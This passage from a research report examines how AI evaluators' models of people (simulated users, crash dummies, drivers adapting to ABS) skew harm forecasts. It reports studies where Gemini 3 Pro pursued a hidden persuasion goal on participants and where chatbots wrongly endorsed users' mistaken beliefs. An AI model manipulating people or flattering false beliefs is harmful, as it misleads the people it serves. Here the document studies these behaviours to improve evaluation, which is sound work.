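The results of the automatic check of the records matched people's judgments even less. People judged 71% of the conversations that failed the check to be successful. Some of these customers may have been happy with a wrong booking, and in other cases the check may have been too strict. A harm forecast would need to distinguish these cases, because a customer who does not notice a mistake cannot correct it.

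Zhou and colleagues combined conversational style, ratings and success rates into an index from 0 to 100. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. More capable models were not consistently more realistic. In a small trial on 50 tasks, the researchers described people's typical behaviour to GPT-5-mini and asked it to behave that way. Some of its habits became more human, but its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

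The people in this study were also role-playing. A traveller spending their own money might check a booking more carefully than a participant following instructions, so even the failure rate measured with people may differ from the rate in real use.

### Errors that depend on the task and the speaker

An overall success rate can be nearly right while the forecasts for particular tasks are badly wrong. For *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for 18 of τ-bench's shopping tasks. They had sorted the tasks into six difficulty levels by how often a GPT-4o agent succeeded in five runs with a simulated customer. The levels ran from 0% to 100%, so the average with simulated customers was 50% by design. With Americans, it was 45.2%.

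But on the tasks where the agent had always failed with the simulated customer, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with Americans. On those where it had succeeded in 60% of simulated runs, it succeeded only 39.0% of the time with Americans. Across all six levels, the simulated rate was wrong by an average of 15.1 percentage points. Chance may explain part of the improvement on the hardest tasks, because the researchers chose tasks that the agent had failed five times in a row, and a few more runs with the same simulator would probably have brought some successes. This effect is less likely to explain the drop from 60% to 39%, although each level contained only three tasks.

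The error also depended on who was speaking. For participants aged 18 to 34, the results were:

| Group | Agent's success with people | Average error of the simulated rate |
|---|---|---|
| Speakers of Standard American English | 49.2% | 13.0 points |
| Speakers of African American English | 41.0% | 18.9 points |
| India | 46.2% | 18.9 points |
| Kenya | 43.5% | 15.6 points |
| Nigeria | 43.7% | 17.6 points |

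Success rates did not differ significantly between countries, but with all ages combined, they did differ significantly between American speakers of Standard American English and African American English. The gap was widest among people over 55, where the agent succeeded with 52.1% of Standard American English speakers and 33.4% of African American English speakers, though the latter group had only 22 members. A forecast based on one simulated customer would give both groups the same risk of a failed order.

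Changing the simulator can change the result as much as changing the agent might. The same agent's success rate on all 115 shopping tasks was 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did.

Seshadri and colleagues also read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people, and judged who was responsible. They blamed the agent alone for 49% of the failures with simulated customers but only about a quarter of those with people. People caused 62% of the failures in their own conversations, for example by misunderstanding the agent or doing only part of what the task required. A developer who worked only from the simulated failures would concentrate on the agent's execution and might never improve how it handles confused customers. But the experiment probably caused some of the confusion, because participants had to follow written instructions,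 whereas real customers already know what they want.

### Simulated users who correct the chatbot

A chatbot that gives wrong advice does less damage if users notice and object. In *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, Huang (2026) tested whether simulated users object as real ones do, using 1,777 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with chatbots. In each one, the chatbot had clearly challenged or endorsed something the user believed. A simulator read the conversation up to that point and wrote the user's next message, which Huang compared with the person's actual message.

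People pushed back after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements. The main simulator, built on GPT-6 Luna, pushed back after 27.1% of both. A further analysis, which Huang had not planned in advance, suggests that the simulator was responding to whether the chatbot was right:

| What the chatbot did | People who pushed back | Simulated users who pushed back |
|---|---|---|
| Challenged the user, correctly | 19.3% | 21.1% |
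| Challenged the user, wrongly | 23.8% | 48.8% |
| Endorsed the user's belief, correctly | 7.2% | 16.2% |
| Endorsed the user's belief, wrongly | 12.2% | 58.1% |

In one conversation, a user argued that nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the chatbot agreed with part of the argument. The real user then repeated the claim, but the simulated user, which was supposed to play someone who believed the claim, explained why it was mistaken.

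The last row of the table matters most for harm. Suppose a chatbot wrongly agrees with 1,000 people who have a mistaken belief about their medicine, and that only those who object are safe. The simulator would predict that 419 people are at risk, when the real number would be 878. The example treats silence as acceptance, but a person may say nothing and still ignore the advice. Huang's percentages also leave out users who ended the conversation. Another language model from the same family as the simulator labeled the chatbot's positions as correct or incorrect, so the two models may share some mistakes.

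Two other simulators, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, changed their behaviour after a challenge about as much as people did, but they objected far too often overall, in up to half of the conversations with a challenge. Huang also told the main simulator to use only knowledge the user had shown. In a smaller sample, this reduced its objections to wrong endorsements from 57% to 41%, still several times the human rate.

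### Caution about privacy and trust in AI answers

Simulated users can also be more careful than people. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes*, turned 15 published studies of people into 30 tests and ran them on 12 models. On a scale where 100 means perfect agreement with the human results, the models averaged between 50 and 64. Larger models often did worse than smaller ones from the same family, and more reasoning did not help GPT-5. This fits the gambling experiments, in which models that reasoned more chose more rationally than people do.

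Eleven of the tests concern behaviour, and their scores are less impressive than they look. Each of these tests compares how often simulated people do something under two conditions, such as giving personal details on a casual website and on a formal one. If r is the first rate divided by the second, and people in the original study did it more under the first condition, the score for any r from 1 to 100 is

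50 + 50 × ln r / ln 100

A simulation that shows no effect therefore scores 50. The median score on the behaviour tests was 51.5, or a ratio of only 1.15. The formula also doesn't account for the size of the effect in people, so a simulator that exaggerates an effect can score higher than one that matches it.

In one of the original studies, people who could control which of their answers would be published revealed more sensitive information, apparently because control made them feel safe. Some simulated populations revealed less. A company that tested a new privacy setting on one of these populations might conclude that the setting protects users, when it could lead them to expose more about themselves.

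The results depended heavily on how the researchers wrote the personas. When personas described only a general attitude to privacy, nearly all of the 100 simulated people gave a website false information, whether or not it linked to a privacy policy. When personas described how the person behaves in that kind of situation, all 100 gave false information without the link but only 21 did with it, which was close to the link's effect on real people. But on a question about shredding personal documents, the situation-specific personas produced 754 top scores out of 759. Only one of these simulated people mentioned not having the equipment, compared with 125 of those with general personas. A tester who didn't already know the human result would have trouble telling which kind of persona was more accurate.

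Harm predictions also depend on how much the AI assumes people trust AI answers, because a wrong answer usually hurts only people who rely on it. *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (Wang and Hu, 2026) used simulated users to try to replicate an earlier study called Rel-A.I. In that study, people saw the beginning of an AI's answer, in wording that ranged from confident to hesitant, and chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up themselves.

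On college mathematics questions, people relied on 90% of confident answers and 15% of hesitant ones. Simulated users based on Phi-3.5 relied on 95% and 83%, and those based on Mistral 7B relied on 10% and 0%. Someone using these simulations to test whether hesitant wording prevents over-reliance would wrongly conclude from Phi-3.5 that it hardly helps, or from Mistral 7B that there is little reliance to prevent.

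Mistral Small, the most accurate simulator in a second version of the test, was still wrong about the rates by 22.5 percentage points on average. Its predictions of how reliance differs between subjects, such as mathematics and law, were off by 8.3 points, while assuming no difference would have given an error of only 4.6. Wang and Hu used open models from 2024, so newer ones might do better. They also had only a published table of human results, and had to reconstruct which questions had appeared with which wording.

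### The same advice for a more vulnerable user

Even a perfectly realistic conversation does not show how much damage bad advice would do, because that depends on who follows it. Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro common questions about health and money. People who reported professional experience in those fields had written profiles of hypothetical clients with low, medium or high vulnerability. A highly vulnerable client might be in debt, chronically ill and isolated.

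A judge model scored each reply for safety from 1 to 7, first with no information about the user and then with a profile. Without a profile, the replies scored about 5, or "safe". With a profile, the same replies scored 5 to 6 for users with low vulnerability and about 3, or "somewhat unsafe", for those with high vulnerability. For users with medium vulnerability, the score fell by about a point on health questions and hardly changed on financial ones.

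The chatbots had answered without any personal details, so the researchers also tested whether users could solve the problem by describing themselves. They added up to five facts to each question, choosing either facts that professionals considered important or facts that ordinary users said they would mention. The score for highly vulnerable users rose from 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the score the judge gave without seeing the profile.

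Kempermann and colleagues did not check the judge's scores against human experts' scores, and nobody acted on the advice. The judge may also have given lower scores because a long list of someone's problems suggested that it was expected to find danger. The direction of the change is believable, but we cannot convert two points on this scale into a number of injuries.

Still, a simple calculation shows why a test with typical users can miss much of the harm. Suppose a piece of advice injures 1 in 1,000 ordinary users and 1 in 50 vulnerable ones, who make up 5% of the total. The overall rate is then

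0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.00195

This is almost twice the rate for ordinary users, and about half of the injuries happen to one user in twenty.

### What simulated patients get wrong

A chatbot can adapt its advice to a patient's vulnerability only if it learns of it, which depends on how the patient talks. *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated patients with human actors in 21 practice consultations about breathing problems. Ten language models received a summary of each case and answered the clinician's original questions one by one.

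The actors' replies averaged 12.9 words. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to this, but several models wrote around three times as much, and Mixtral-8x7B averaged 89.7 words. All ten models used fewer hesitations and fillers than the actors. On two automatic measures, the models' replies were also closer in meaning to what the clinician had just said than the actors' replies were.

Longer and more relevant answers from simulated patients could make a medical chatbot look better at taking a patient's history than it is. A real patient might answer a question about medicines with "just the usual ones" and leave the chatbot to discover that these include a blood thinner. The study does not test this directly, because the clinician's questions were fixed, so an odd answer could not change the rest of the consultation. The study also compared the simulated patients with actors, whom medical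 schools use for training, and people who are really short of breath may talk differently from both.

### Manipulation, mental health and dependence

These comparisons measured conversations, choices and ratings, but none measured harm to a user. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) came closer by measuring how a chatbot changed people's beliefs and behaviour. In nine experiments by Google DeepMind, 10,101 people in the US, the UK and India considered a question about public policy, finance or health. Some discussed it with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of persuading them, and others read one-sided information cards. Participants rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after, then decided whether to make commitments, including one that involved money.

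The model could change people's beliefs and behaviour, and the results differed between subjects and countries. How often it used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how often it succeeded. That is a problem for tests such as ImpactBench, which use a chatbot's behaviour as a proxy for its effect on people.

Akbulut and colleagues argue that manipulation succeeds only when a person changes their mind, so a test with simulated users is limited by how realistic those users are. Their experiments had no simulated participants, so we cannot tell whether simulated users would have changed their beliefs by similar amounts or for the same reasons. The experiments also could not ethically cause serious harm, so even the results from real people are only a proxy for the harm being forecast.

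Mental health research has many simulated conversations but no matching human results. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) simulates 30 people, some with delusions, who become more distressed during a conversation. Each person gets worse on a set schedule, for instance after every four messages. This tests how a chatbot responds to growing distress, but not whether it causes the distress, because the simulated person gets worse on schedule whatever the chatbot says.

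*Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) starts from 18 real cases in which conversations with AI contributed to serious psychological harm. The researchers varied the age, sex and wealth of the people involved to create 2,160 scenarios, and a judge model decided whether each chatbot reply would make further harm more or less likely. Using real cases makes the scenarios more believable, but because all of the cases ended badly, they cannot show how often similar conversations end well.

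The realism of a simulated person in crisis is hard to judge. *VERA-MH* (2026), a safety test with simulated users at risk of harming themselves, had clinicians rate its conversations for realism. Its developers warn against relying on those ratings, because clinicians mostly know how patients talk in therapy, and people are usually more direct with chatbots.

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to comparing simulated users with real people on emotional topics. In the study, 530 people from 52 countries talked to four AI models about several subjects, including their emotional wellbeing. GPT-4o then played each participant, using that person's own description of themselves and their values. Real conversations about wellbeing varied more than those on any other subject, but the simulated ones were much alike. A test based on simulated conversations could therefore miss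 the unusual ones in which someone is most at risk.

The conversations also developed differently. When real people talked with chatbots, more flattery and agreement from one side predicted slightly more from the other in the next message, but when a simulated user became more flattering, the chatbot became less so. If harmful delusions or attachments grow through this kind of mutual encouragement, the process may stop in simulated conversations before it becomes visible. Kirk and colleagues did not measure delusions or attachment, and their simulator is now an old model. Neither they nor Akbulut and colleagues measured whether people became dependent on a chatbot, so neither study can be used to check a simulated forecast of dependence against human results.

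### The case for simulation

Many of the researchers who found these faults still recommend simulated users. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) describes them as cheaper than trials with live users and less dependent on private data. Testers can repeat the same conversations whenever a developer changes the system and simulate a suicidal teenager without putting a real one in danger.

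Cost is the weaker part of this argument. The 530 participants in *PRISM-X* earned £12 an hour for an average of 52 minutes, or about £5,500 in total. A large company could easily afford that for an important product, but it could not repeat the experiment after every small change.

Simulated users are most clearly useful for finding possible failures. If a chatbot encourages a simulated user to stop taking their medicine, it can give that reply, however unrealistic the user was. The simulator only has to produce conversations that could happen, even if it doesn't produce them as often as people would. Li and colleagues consider current simulations good enough for suggesting what might go wrong, and Jang and colleagues intend their test as a screen before trials with people. But this kind of search finds only the failures that simulated users provoke, and Seshadri and colleagues found that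 people provoke many others.

The evidence that simulators can rank systems is also encouraging. In *PRISM-X*, the simulated participants' overall preferences among the four models correlated with people's at 0.98 or 0.99. When the simulators held their own conversations, they ranked all four models in the same order as people did. A random order would match 1 time in 24, so this is reasonable but not overwhelming evidence. When the simulators instead read the real participants' conversations, they swapped the top two models, which people had rated almost equally.

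The simulators were much worse at predicting each person's preferences. Those that held their own conversations picked the person's favourite model 32% of the time, against 25% for guessing. They also chose the model listed first in their instructions as the best in 45% of cases, and the one listed last in only 7%. Kirk and colleagues had shuffled the order, so this bias largely cancelled out in the overall ranking, but it would have badly skewed the results of a test that always listed the models in the same order.

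An error about people can also reverse the ranking of two systems when one depends on its users more than the other, as in the choice between the operator and the automatic cut-off. Suppose chatbot A wrongly endorses a user's dangerous belief in 8% of conversations, and the user comes to harm unless they object. Chatbot B never does this, but causes harm that no user could prevent in 4% of conversations. With Huang's simulated users, who objected to 58% of wrong endorsements, A would cause harm in 3.4% of conversations and look safer than B. With real users, who objected to 12%, A would cause harm in 7.0% of conversations, more than B.

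Zhou and colleagues suggest using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks in each area to check whether the ranking and main conclusions hold. For chatbots A and B, that smaller set would have to include conversations in which the user starts with a dangerous belief.

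## Errors that recur and the direction in which they move harm estimates

The analysts who underrated the stuck water gauges and the language models that played helpful customers worked in completely different ways, but both made hard situations look easier than they were. Other errors recur too, and they do not all make harm look smaller:

| Assumption about people | Where the evidence comes from | Effect on the harm estimate |
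|---|---|---|
| They perform ideally or like experts | Pilots' responses to collision warnings; language models' predictions of gambles | Either, but smaller where people are the safeguard |
| They vary little | Crews facing the same simulated accident; repeated answers from one language model | Either |
| They find hard cases almost as easy as ordinary ones | Error probabilities for control-room crews; tests with simulated customers | Smaller |
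| They do the task without its distractions | The simulator test of the 737 MAX | Smaller |
| Their errors depend on each other in a way that they don't | Crews' second chance to cool the reactor | Either: larger in that case, smaller if the analyst misses a real link |
| They resemble one reference person | Crash injuries of women and men; chatbot customers who speak different dialects | Either, but smaller for people who are easier to hurt than the reference person |
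| They behave the same after the product changes | Taxi drivers with anti-lock brakes; users who approve an agent's commands | Either |

Each kind of evidence has limits. The control-room studies compared numerical predictions with what crews did, but few crews took part. The experiments on language models cover thousands of choices, but they measure outcomes such as bad bets and failed bookings rather than injuries. Crash statistics count real injuries, but the causes are harder to determine.

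Engineering models and language models share four of these errors: they assume ideal performance, predict too little variation, treat hard cases as easy, and use an unrepresentative reference person. In engineering, the missing variation can be between crews. *Assessment of HRA Method Predictions against Operating Crew Performance* reports that crews took different paths through the same procedures and divided the work differently. Their early actions also changed which signs of trouble they saw later. Analysts may have paid too little attention to these differences.

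The evidence for the other three comes from people using equipment or software, not from comparisons with language models. Language models may well make these errors too.

Simulated users often corrected a chatbot's mistakes that real users accepted, apparently because the language model had the right answer and the people it simulated did not. This error seems peculiar to language models, since an engineering model contains only the knowledge an analyst gives it.

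### Where the evidence conflicts

Simulated customers made an AI agent's job easier on average, but with real Americans the agent completed almost a third of the tasks it had always failed with a simulated customer. A forecaster who lowered every success rate to correct the average would still underestimate the agent on those tasks.

The evidence also conflicts on whether training a language model on human behaviour makes it more realistic. It helped Centaur, the model trained on psychology experiments. But Zhou and colleagues tested four models that developers had trained to imitate users or behave like people. These scored between 47 and 67 on a 100-point realism index, while the best general-purpose model scored 76. Size may be part of the reason, since three of the four have only seven or eight billion parameters and Centaur has 70 billion. More capable GPT models tended to simulate customers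 more realistically, but this pattern did not hold reliably for other developers' models.

Models of humans can also be too pessimistic. Many of the control-room analysts and one model of autopilot use underrated people's ability to recover from a failure. A language model that ignores people's caution can exaggerate losses from risky investments.

An AI that overrates people's skill will underestimate harm when they are trying to prevent it and overestimate harm when they are trying to cause it. For example, if a chatbot explains how to pick a lock, most readers will probably fail at the first attempt. An AI that assumed they all had a locksmith's skill would predict too many burglaries.

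### A man's body as the standard

A car's crash rating is a harm prediction that uses a dummy as its model of a human. According to *Vehicle Safety* (2023), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, sensors in the dummy measure forces and movements during a crash, and researchers convert these into probabilities of injury, partly using data from tests on dead bodies. The rating can therefore be wrong for people whose bodies respond differently from the dummy's.

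Engineers built the first crash test dummy in 1949 to make aircraft safer for pilots. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has used dummies since the 1970s. According to NHTSA's *Progress with THOR-05F, WorldSID-05F, and Female Crash Safety Research* (2026), early work centred on a midsize male dummy, which engineers then scaled down to represent a small woman and up to represent a large man.

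Regulators asked for a female dummy in 1980 and carmakers petitioned for one in 1996, but NHTSA did not put one in a car until 2003, according to Consumer Reports' *Crash Test Bias*. That dummy represents the smallest 5% of women by mid-1970s standards, and it is small enough to also represent a child of 12 or 13. Vogel (2026) objects that the female dummies now in use are just smaller versions of male ones and lack important details of women's bodies. NHTSA also puts them in the driver's seat in only one test, in which the car hits a pole sideways.

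Americans' bodies have also changed. The dummy that has represented a mid-sized man since 1986 is now closer in size to a mid-sized American woman, according to GAO's *Vehicle Crash Tests*. It still does not model her well, because women also differ from men in bone density, ligaments and the size of the neck relative to the head, according to GAO's 2023 report. The report also says that the dummies then in use had no sensors in the lower legs, where women have a particularly high risk of injury.

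### Injuries to women and men in similar crashes

*Sex-Based Differences in Odds of Motor Vehicle Crash Injury Outcomes*, by NHTSA researchers (Craig, Atwood and colleagues, 2026), is the most extensive recent comparison. It uses US crash investigations from 2000 to 2022 to compare women's and men's odds of 25 injury outcomes in six categories of crash, adjusting for up to 23 other characteristics of the people, vehicles and crashes. Women had significantly higher odds in 39 of the 150 comparisons and men in none. If sex made no difference, we would expect about four significant results in each direction by chance, although the comparisons overlap and so are not independent.

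The difference depends on how severe the injury is. A ratio above 1 means higher odds for women:

| Injury | Frontal crashes | All crashes except rollovers | Rollovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate or worse | 1.46 (significant) | 1.39 (significant) | 1.55 (significant) |
| Serious or worse | 1.16 | 1.15 | 1.61 (significant) |
| Severe or worse | 1.03 | 0.98 | 1.25 |
| Fatal | 0.82 | 0.89 | 1.05 |

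Injuries to the legs and arms differed most consistently between women and men. In frontal crashes, women's odds of a moderate or worse foot or ankle injury were 2.28 times men's.

In its announcement, NHTSA described the first figure in the table as a 46% higher risk, but it is a ratio of odds, and odds are the chance of injury divided by the chance of no injury. The two measures are close here because most people in these crashes escape such injuries. If 6% of men are injured, 46% higher odds mean that about 8.5% of women are, which is a 42% higher risk. A forecast that used the men's rate for everybody would be 29% too low for women but only 16% too low for both sexes together, because women were 46% of the people in frontal crashes.

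These figures rely on many estimated values. About 68% of the occupants lacked at least one piece of information, and the change in speed was missing for 47%. Craig and colleagues filled the gaps with values from other cases. They also corrected an earlier version of the study, published in 2023, which had wrongly left out people with no injury to the body part being studied. The results for body parts were split fairly evenly between the sexes in that version, but shifted towards higher odds for women after the correction.

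Findings on deaths are less consistent. *Female Crash Fatality Risk Relative to Males for Similar Physical Impacts* (Noh, Atwood and colleagues, 2022) compared drivers with front-seat passengers in the same vehicle and crash. It estimated that a woman's risk of death was 19.9% higher than a man's in vehicles from model years 1960 to 1999, but only 2.9% higher in those from 2015 to 2020. The second figure is uncertain by 9.8 percentage points either way, so the gap in the newest vehicles could be zero or more than 12%.

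Craig and colleagues found slightly lower odds of death for women, as the table shows. When they considered only vehicles with a driver and a front passenger, at least one of whom had died, women's odds were 12% higher than men's, though the difference was not statistically significant. The estimate is close to the 13.5% that Noh and colleagues had found for crashes from 2000 to 2019. Much of the disagreement seems to come from which crashes the researchers counted.

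IIHS's *Fatality Facts 2023* (2025) reports that more than twice as many men as women died on the roads in nearly every year from 1975 to 2023. But the higher risk for women appears when researchers compare crashes of similar severity.

### How much vehicles and crashes explain

Women and men also drive different vehicles and have different kinds of crashes. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation, argues that this explains much of the gap. In its *Vehicle choice, crash differences help explain greater injury risks for women* (2021), about 70% of the women who crashed and about 60% of the men were in cars. More than 20% of the men and fewer than 5% of the women were in pickups. Men also tended to be in heavier vehicles of each type, and in side and rear collisions they were more often driving the vehicle that hit the other.

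In front crashes of all kinds, IIHS found that women were three times as likely as men to have a moderate injury, such as a broken bone, and twice as likely to have a serious one, such as a collapsed lung. IIHS then looked only at crashes in which an airbag had inflated and a difference in vehicle size was unlikely to have mattered much. The gap in serious injuries nearly disappeared, but women were still twice as likely to have a moderate injury, so only half of their excess relative risk was gone. For moderate leg injuries, women's risk was still more than two and a half times men's.

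Craig and colleagues adjusted for the vehicles' relative weights and still found a gap, but a smaller one than in some earlier research, such as a 2019 study by Forman and colleagues that found women's odds of moderate or worse injury in frontal crashes were 2.4 times men's. Craig and colleagues' data include more recent vehicles and also cover people in back seats and people without seat belts. NHTSA and IIHS emphasize different points, but their results agree fairly well. Both find that women have moderate injuries more often than men in comparable frontal crashes, especially to the legs, and neither finds a clear difference in serious injuries.

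The right comparison depends on what the forecast is for. To predict how many women will be injured next year, we should include the effects of the vehicles they drive and the crashes they have, so adjusting for vehicle weight would make the forecast worse. To decide whether a particular seat protects women as well as men, we have to compare them in the same seat and the same crash, and the result would be misleading if we didn't adjust for vehicle weight.

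*Average female and male dummy responses in rear impact tests* (Svensson, Linder and Kullgren, 2026) makes that second comparison directly. The researchers put dummies of an average woman and an average man in seats from a Saab 9-3 and an Audi A4, then simulated a rear impact at 16 km/h. In real crashes, these seats had protected women's and men's necks to different degrees. The two dummies also moved differently, and the researchers concluded that results from one could not substitute for results from the other. They note that most, but not all, car models protect men from whiplash better than women. The direction of the error can therefore change from one seat to the next.

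### What a better dummy can change

Even an imperfect female dummy seems to have helped. GAO cites a study of crashes in Florida in which women's risk of severe injury fell after NHTSA began requiring the small female dummy in frontal tests. NHTSA had introduced the dummy partly because airbags were killing and injuring small people who sat close to the steering wheel. The agency later required a small female dummy in the side pole test to encourage carmakers to fit side airbags that also protect shorter people. In vehicles with side airbags, women's excess risk of death is close to zero. These vehicles had other improvements too, so the dummies may not be the only reason.

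In November 2025, the US government unveiled the design of a new small female crash test dummy, the THOR-05F. Claims Journal's *Transportation Secretary Unveils Design for Female Crash Test Dummy* (2025) reports that it has more than 150 sensors and can collect three times as many injury measurements as current dummies. NHTSA planned to consider it for official tests after publishing a final rule. Researchers also have to establish how much force injures a woman. NHTSA told Congress in a 2026 report that it was still collecting data from female bodies for the neck, pelvis, shin and ankle, among other parts.

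The THOR-05F still represents a small woman, and people also differ from dummies in age and weight. GAO cites an estimate that a 75-year-old driver is about five times as likely to die as a 21-year-old in a similar crash, a far larger difference than any estimated between the sexes. Craig and colleagues also found that people with a body mass index of at least 30 often had higher odds of injury, and NHTSA has no approved dummy that represents heavier people. Testing an AI agent with one simulated customer has the same weakness, because the agent's success with real people depended on their age and dialect.

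### Taxi drivers with better brakes

A forecast can describe people perfectly as they are today and still be wrong about how they will behave with a new product. The classic case is the anti-lock braking system (ABS), which stops a car's wheels from locking when the driver brakes hard. According to TRL, a British transport research organisation, track and simulator studies had encouraged people to expect that ABS would reduce accidents.

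In *Improved safety through improved technical measures*, Aschenbrenner and Biehl tested this with taxi drivers in Munich. Drivers got taxis with or without ABS at random, so careful drivers could not choose the better brakes. From 1981 to 1983, the drivers with ABS had no fewer accidents than the others, and if anything slightly more. In 1985 and 1986, the researchers also collected data on acceleration, behaviour and attitudes. They identified six ways drivers could offset the benefit of the brakes. For example, some paid less attention because they felt safer, and some overestimated how safe they were in certain conditions.

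The trial tested risk homeostasis theory, which holds that drivers accept a certain level of risk and, if a car becomes safer, drive less carefully until the risk returns to that level. Under this theory, better brakes would have no lasting effect on accidents unless they also changed how much risk drivers accept. A Belgian review by Steunpunt Verkeersveiligheid (2006) also covers an economic account, in which drivers trade safety against other things they want. Such a driver might use part of the improvement to arrive sooner and keep the rest as extra safety.

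We can write the difference as

actual reduction in accidents = reduction if nobody changes × (1 − c)

where c is the share of the benefit that drivers offset. Suppose ABS would prevent 20% of accidents if everyone drove as before. If c is 0.5, it prevents 10%, and if c is 1, it prevents none. If c is 1.2, accidents rise by 4%. The tests on tracks and in simulators could measure the 20%, but they could not show what c would be after years of ordinary driving.

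### How often people offset a safety measure

Taxi drivers may adapt more than most people because they drive all day and can earn more by driving faster. Later evidence suggests that c varies widely and that some apparent compensation has other causes.

In crash records from five US states, cars with ABS were about 32% less likely than other cars to run into the vehicle ahead on wet roads, but about 30% more likely to be hit from behind. The second effect can happen even when the driver with ABS is careful, because a car that stops sooner gives the driver behind less room.

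NHTSA investigated why, with ABS, crashes between vehicles seemed to fall while crashes in which a single car left the road seemed to rise. Riskier driving is one possible explanation. Another is that a car with locked wheels slides straight ahead however hard the driver steers, while a car with ABS still responds and may go off the road.

The Transport Research Laboratory (TRL) found more accidents among women and older men who drove cars with anti-lock brakes (ABS), even when they knew about the system. One explanation it suggested is that younger men may be better able to press the brake pedal hard enough. If so, the problem is partly that the designers assumed a driver who can press harder than some drivers can, and a campaign against careless driving would not help with that.

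In 1949, the statistician Reuben Smeed argued that people would nearly always tend to offset road improvements to some extent, but that there was no reason for the offset to be exact. The long-term record mostly supports him. GAO reports that crash injuries and deaths in the US have fallen overall in recent decades, although deaths rose sharply in 2021. If drivers fully offset safety improvements, a lasting fall would be possible only if they had also come to accept less risk. GAO also cites NHTSA's estimate that seat belts saved almost 375,000 lives between 1975 and 2017. To cancel that out, belted drivers' carelessness would have had to cause about as many extra deaths.

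Evidence from injuries per crash is weaker than it looks. Craig and colleagues found lower odds of injury in newer vehicles in 124 of their 150 comparisons, which shows that these vehicles generally protect people better in a crash. But if drivers of newer cars took more risks and crashed more often, injuries per crash would not reflect the additional crashes.

A forecaster who assumes that nobody will adapt may overestimate the benefit of a safety measure, but one who assumes that adaptation always cancels the benefit would reject measures that save lives. It would help to know in advance which measures people adapt to, but *An investigation of behavioural adaptation to airbags and antilock brakes* (1997), another study of taxi drivers, observed that researchers knew little about which features of a measure determine this. One plausible factor is whether people notice the measure. A driver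 can feel antilock brakes working and learn to rely on them, but an airbag does nothing until there is a crash.

Software users adapt as well. In Anthropic's study of approval prompts, people refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on. A simulated user who starts each test with no memory of earlier prompts would not show this decline. People can also learn to avoid a danger, and then a forecast based on injuries among a product's first users would be too high for later years.

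### Forecasts that change what happens

The Munich drivers were responding to their brakes, but people can also respond to a forecast or to what others do because of it. In 2020, the computer scientist Juan Perdomo and colleagues named this problem performative prediction.

Suppose an AI evaluator forecasts how many people a power saw will injure each year. Without any warnings, the number would be 100. The manufacturer spends more on warnings when the forecast is higher, and each injury in the forecast pays for enough warnings to prevent half an injury:

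actual injuries = 100 − 0.5 × forecast

The evaluator learns from past data that the saw injures 100 people a year, so it forecasts 100. The manufacturer runs a large campaign and 50 people are injured. The forecast looks twice too high, although it prevented 50 injuries. If the developers then retrain the evaluator each year on the latest result, this happens:

| Year | Forecast | Actual injuries |
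|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 50 |
| 2 | 50 | 75 |
| 3 | 75 | 62.5 |
| 4 | 62.5 | 68.75 |

The forecasts gradually settle at about 66.7, where they match the result. Any lower forecast turns out too low, because the manufacturer does too little, and any higher one turns out too high. But more people are injured under the accurate forecast than under the inaccurate one in the first year. Developers who judged the evaluator only by its accuracy would prefer the version under which more people get hurt.

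Retraining does not always make the forecasts converge. If each predicted injury prevented more than one real injury, every correction would overshoot by more than the last. The forecasts would alternate between too high and too low, with growing errors, until something else limited them.

Other forecasts help make themselves true. If an evaluator publishes a forecast of a medicine shortage, patients may stock up and cause one. The data would then seem to confirm the forecast, even if there would have been enough medicine without it.

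The evaluator can avoid some of this confusion by giving a separate forecast for each action that people might take in response. For the saw, it would predict 100 injuries with no campaign and 50 with the large one. Both numbers could be right, and the manufacturer could see how many injuries the campaign would prevent. But to predict the second number, the evaluator needs to know how people respond to warnings, and it cannot learn that from years without a campaign.

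## Testing an AI evaluator's human model before use

Developers can test for errors in an AI evaluator's model of humans before anyone relies on its forecasts. Researchers have tried most of the necessary tests on language models that predict choices, survey answers or the results of experiments. But using the tests together to decide whether an evaluator should be allowed to forecast harm is still a proposal.

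### Inputs, components and outputs

*A Methodical Approach for Developing Valid Human Performance Models*, by Gore, Hooey and colleagues, gives the fullest example of staged testing. NASA researchers tested a MIDAS simulation of two pilots landing at Dallas Fort Worth, starting with its inputs. Eight airline pilots went through the simulated procedure and identified 12 tasks, on a list of 74, to add, remove or reorder. They also rated how demanding each action was. The simulation had treated setting the speed, flaps and landing gear and tuning the radio as ordinary button presses. The pilots' ratings for each of these actions differed significantly from those for a button press, so the researchers gave each action its own values.

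The researchers used components that earlier studies had already tested, such as the SEEV model of where pilots look, and left them unchanged. They then compared the outputs with data from other experiments. The simulated pilots divided their attention between two displays and the window much as real pilots did, with a squared correlation of 0.96. But that comparison had only three points, and three pairs of unrelated numbers would match that well about 6% of the time. The match for workload was weaker.

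Gore and colleagues argue that checking outputs alone is not enough, because a developer can adjust a model until its outputs match the data while it still misrepresents what people do. Two errors can also cancel out. Suppose an evaluator assumes that 40% of users will follow a piece of bad financial advice and that 5% of those will lose their savings. In reality, 10% follow it and 20% of those lose their savings. Both pairs of figures give 2%, so the forecast is correct. The developer then releases an agent that carries out the advice automatically for every user. The evaluator now forecasts that 5% will lose their savings, but the true figure is 20% if the new followers are as likely to lose their savings as the old ones.

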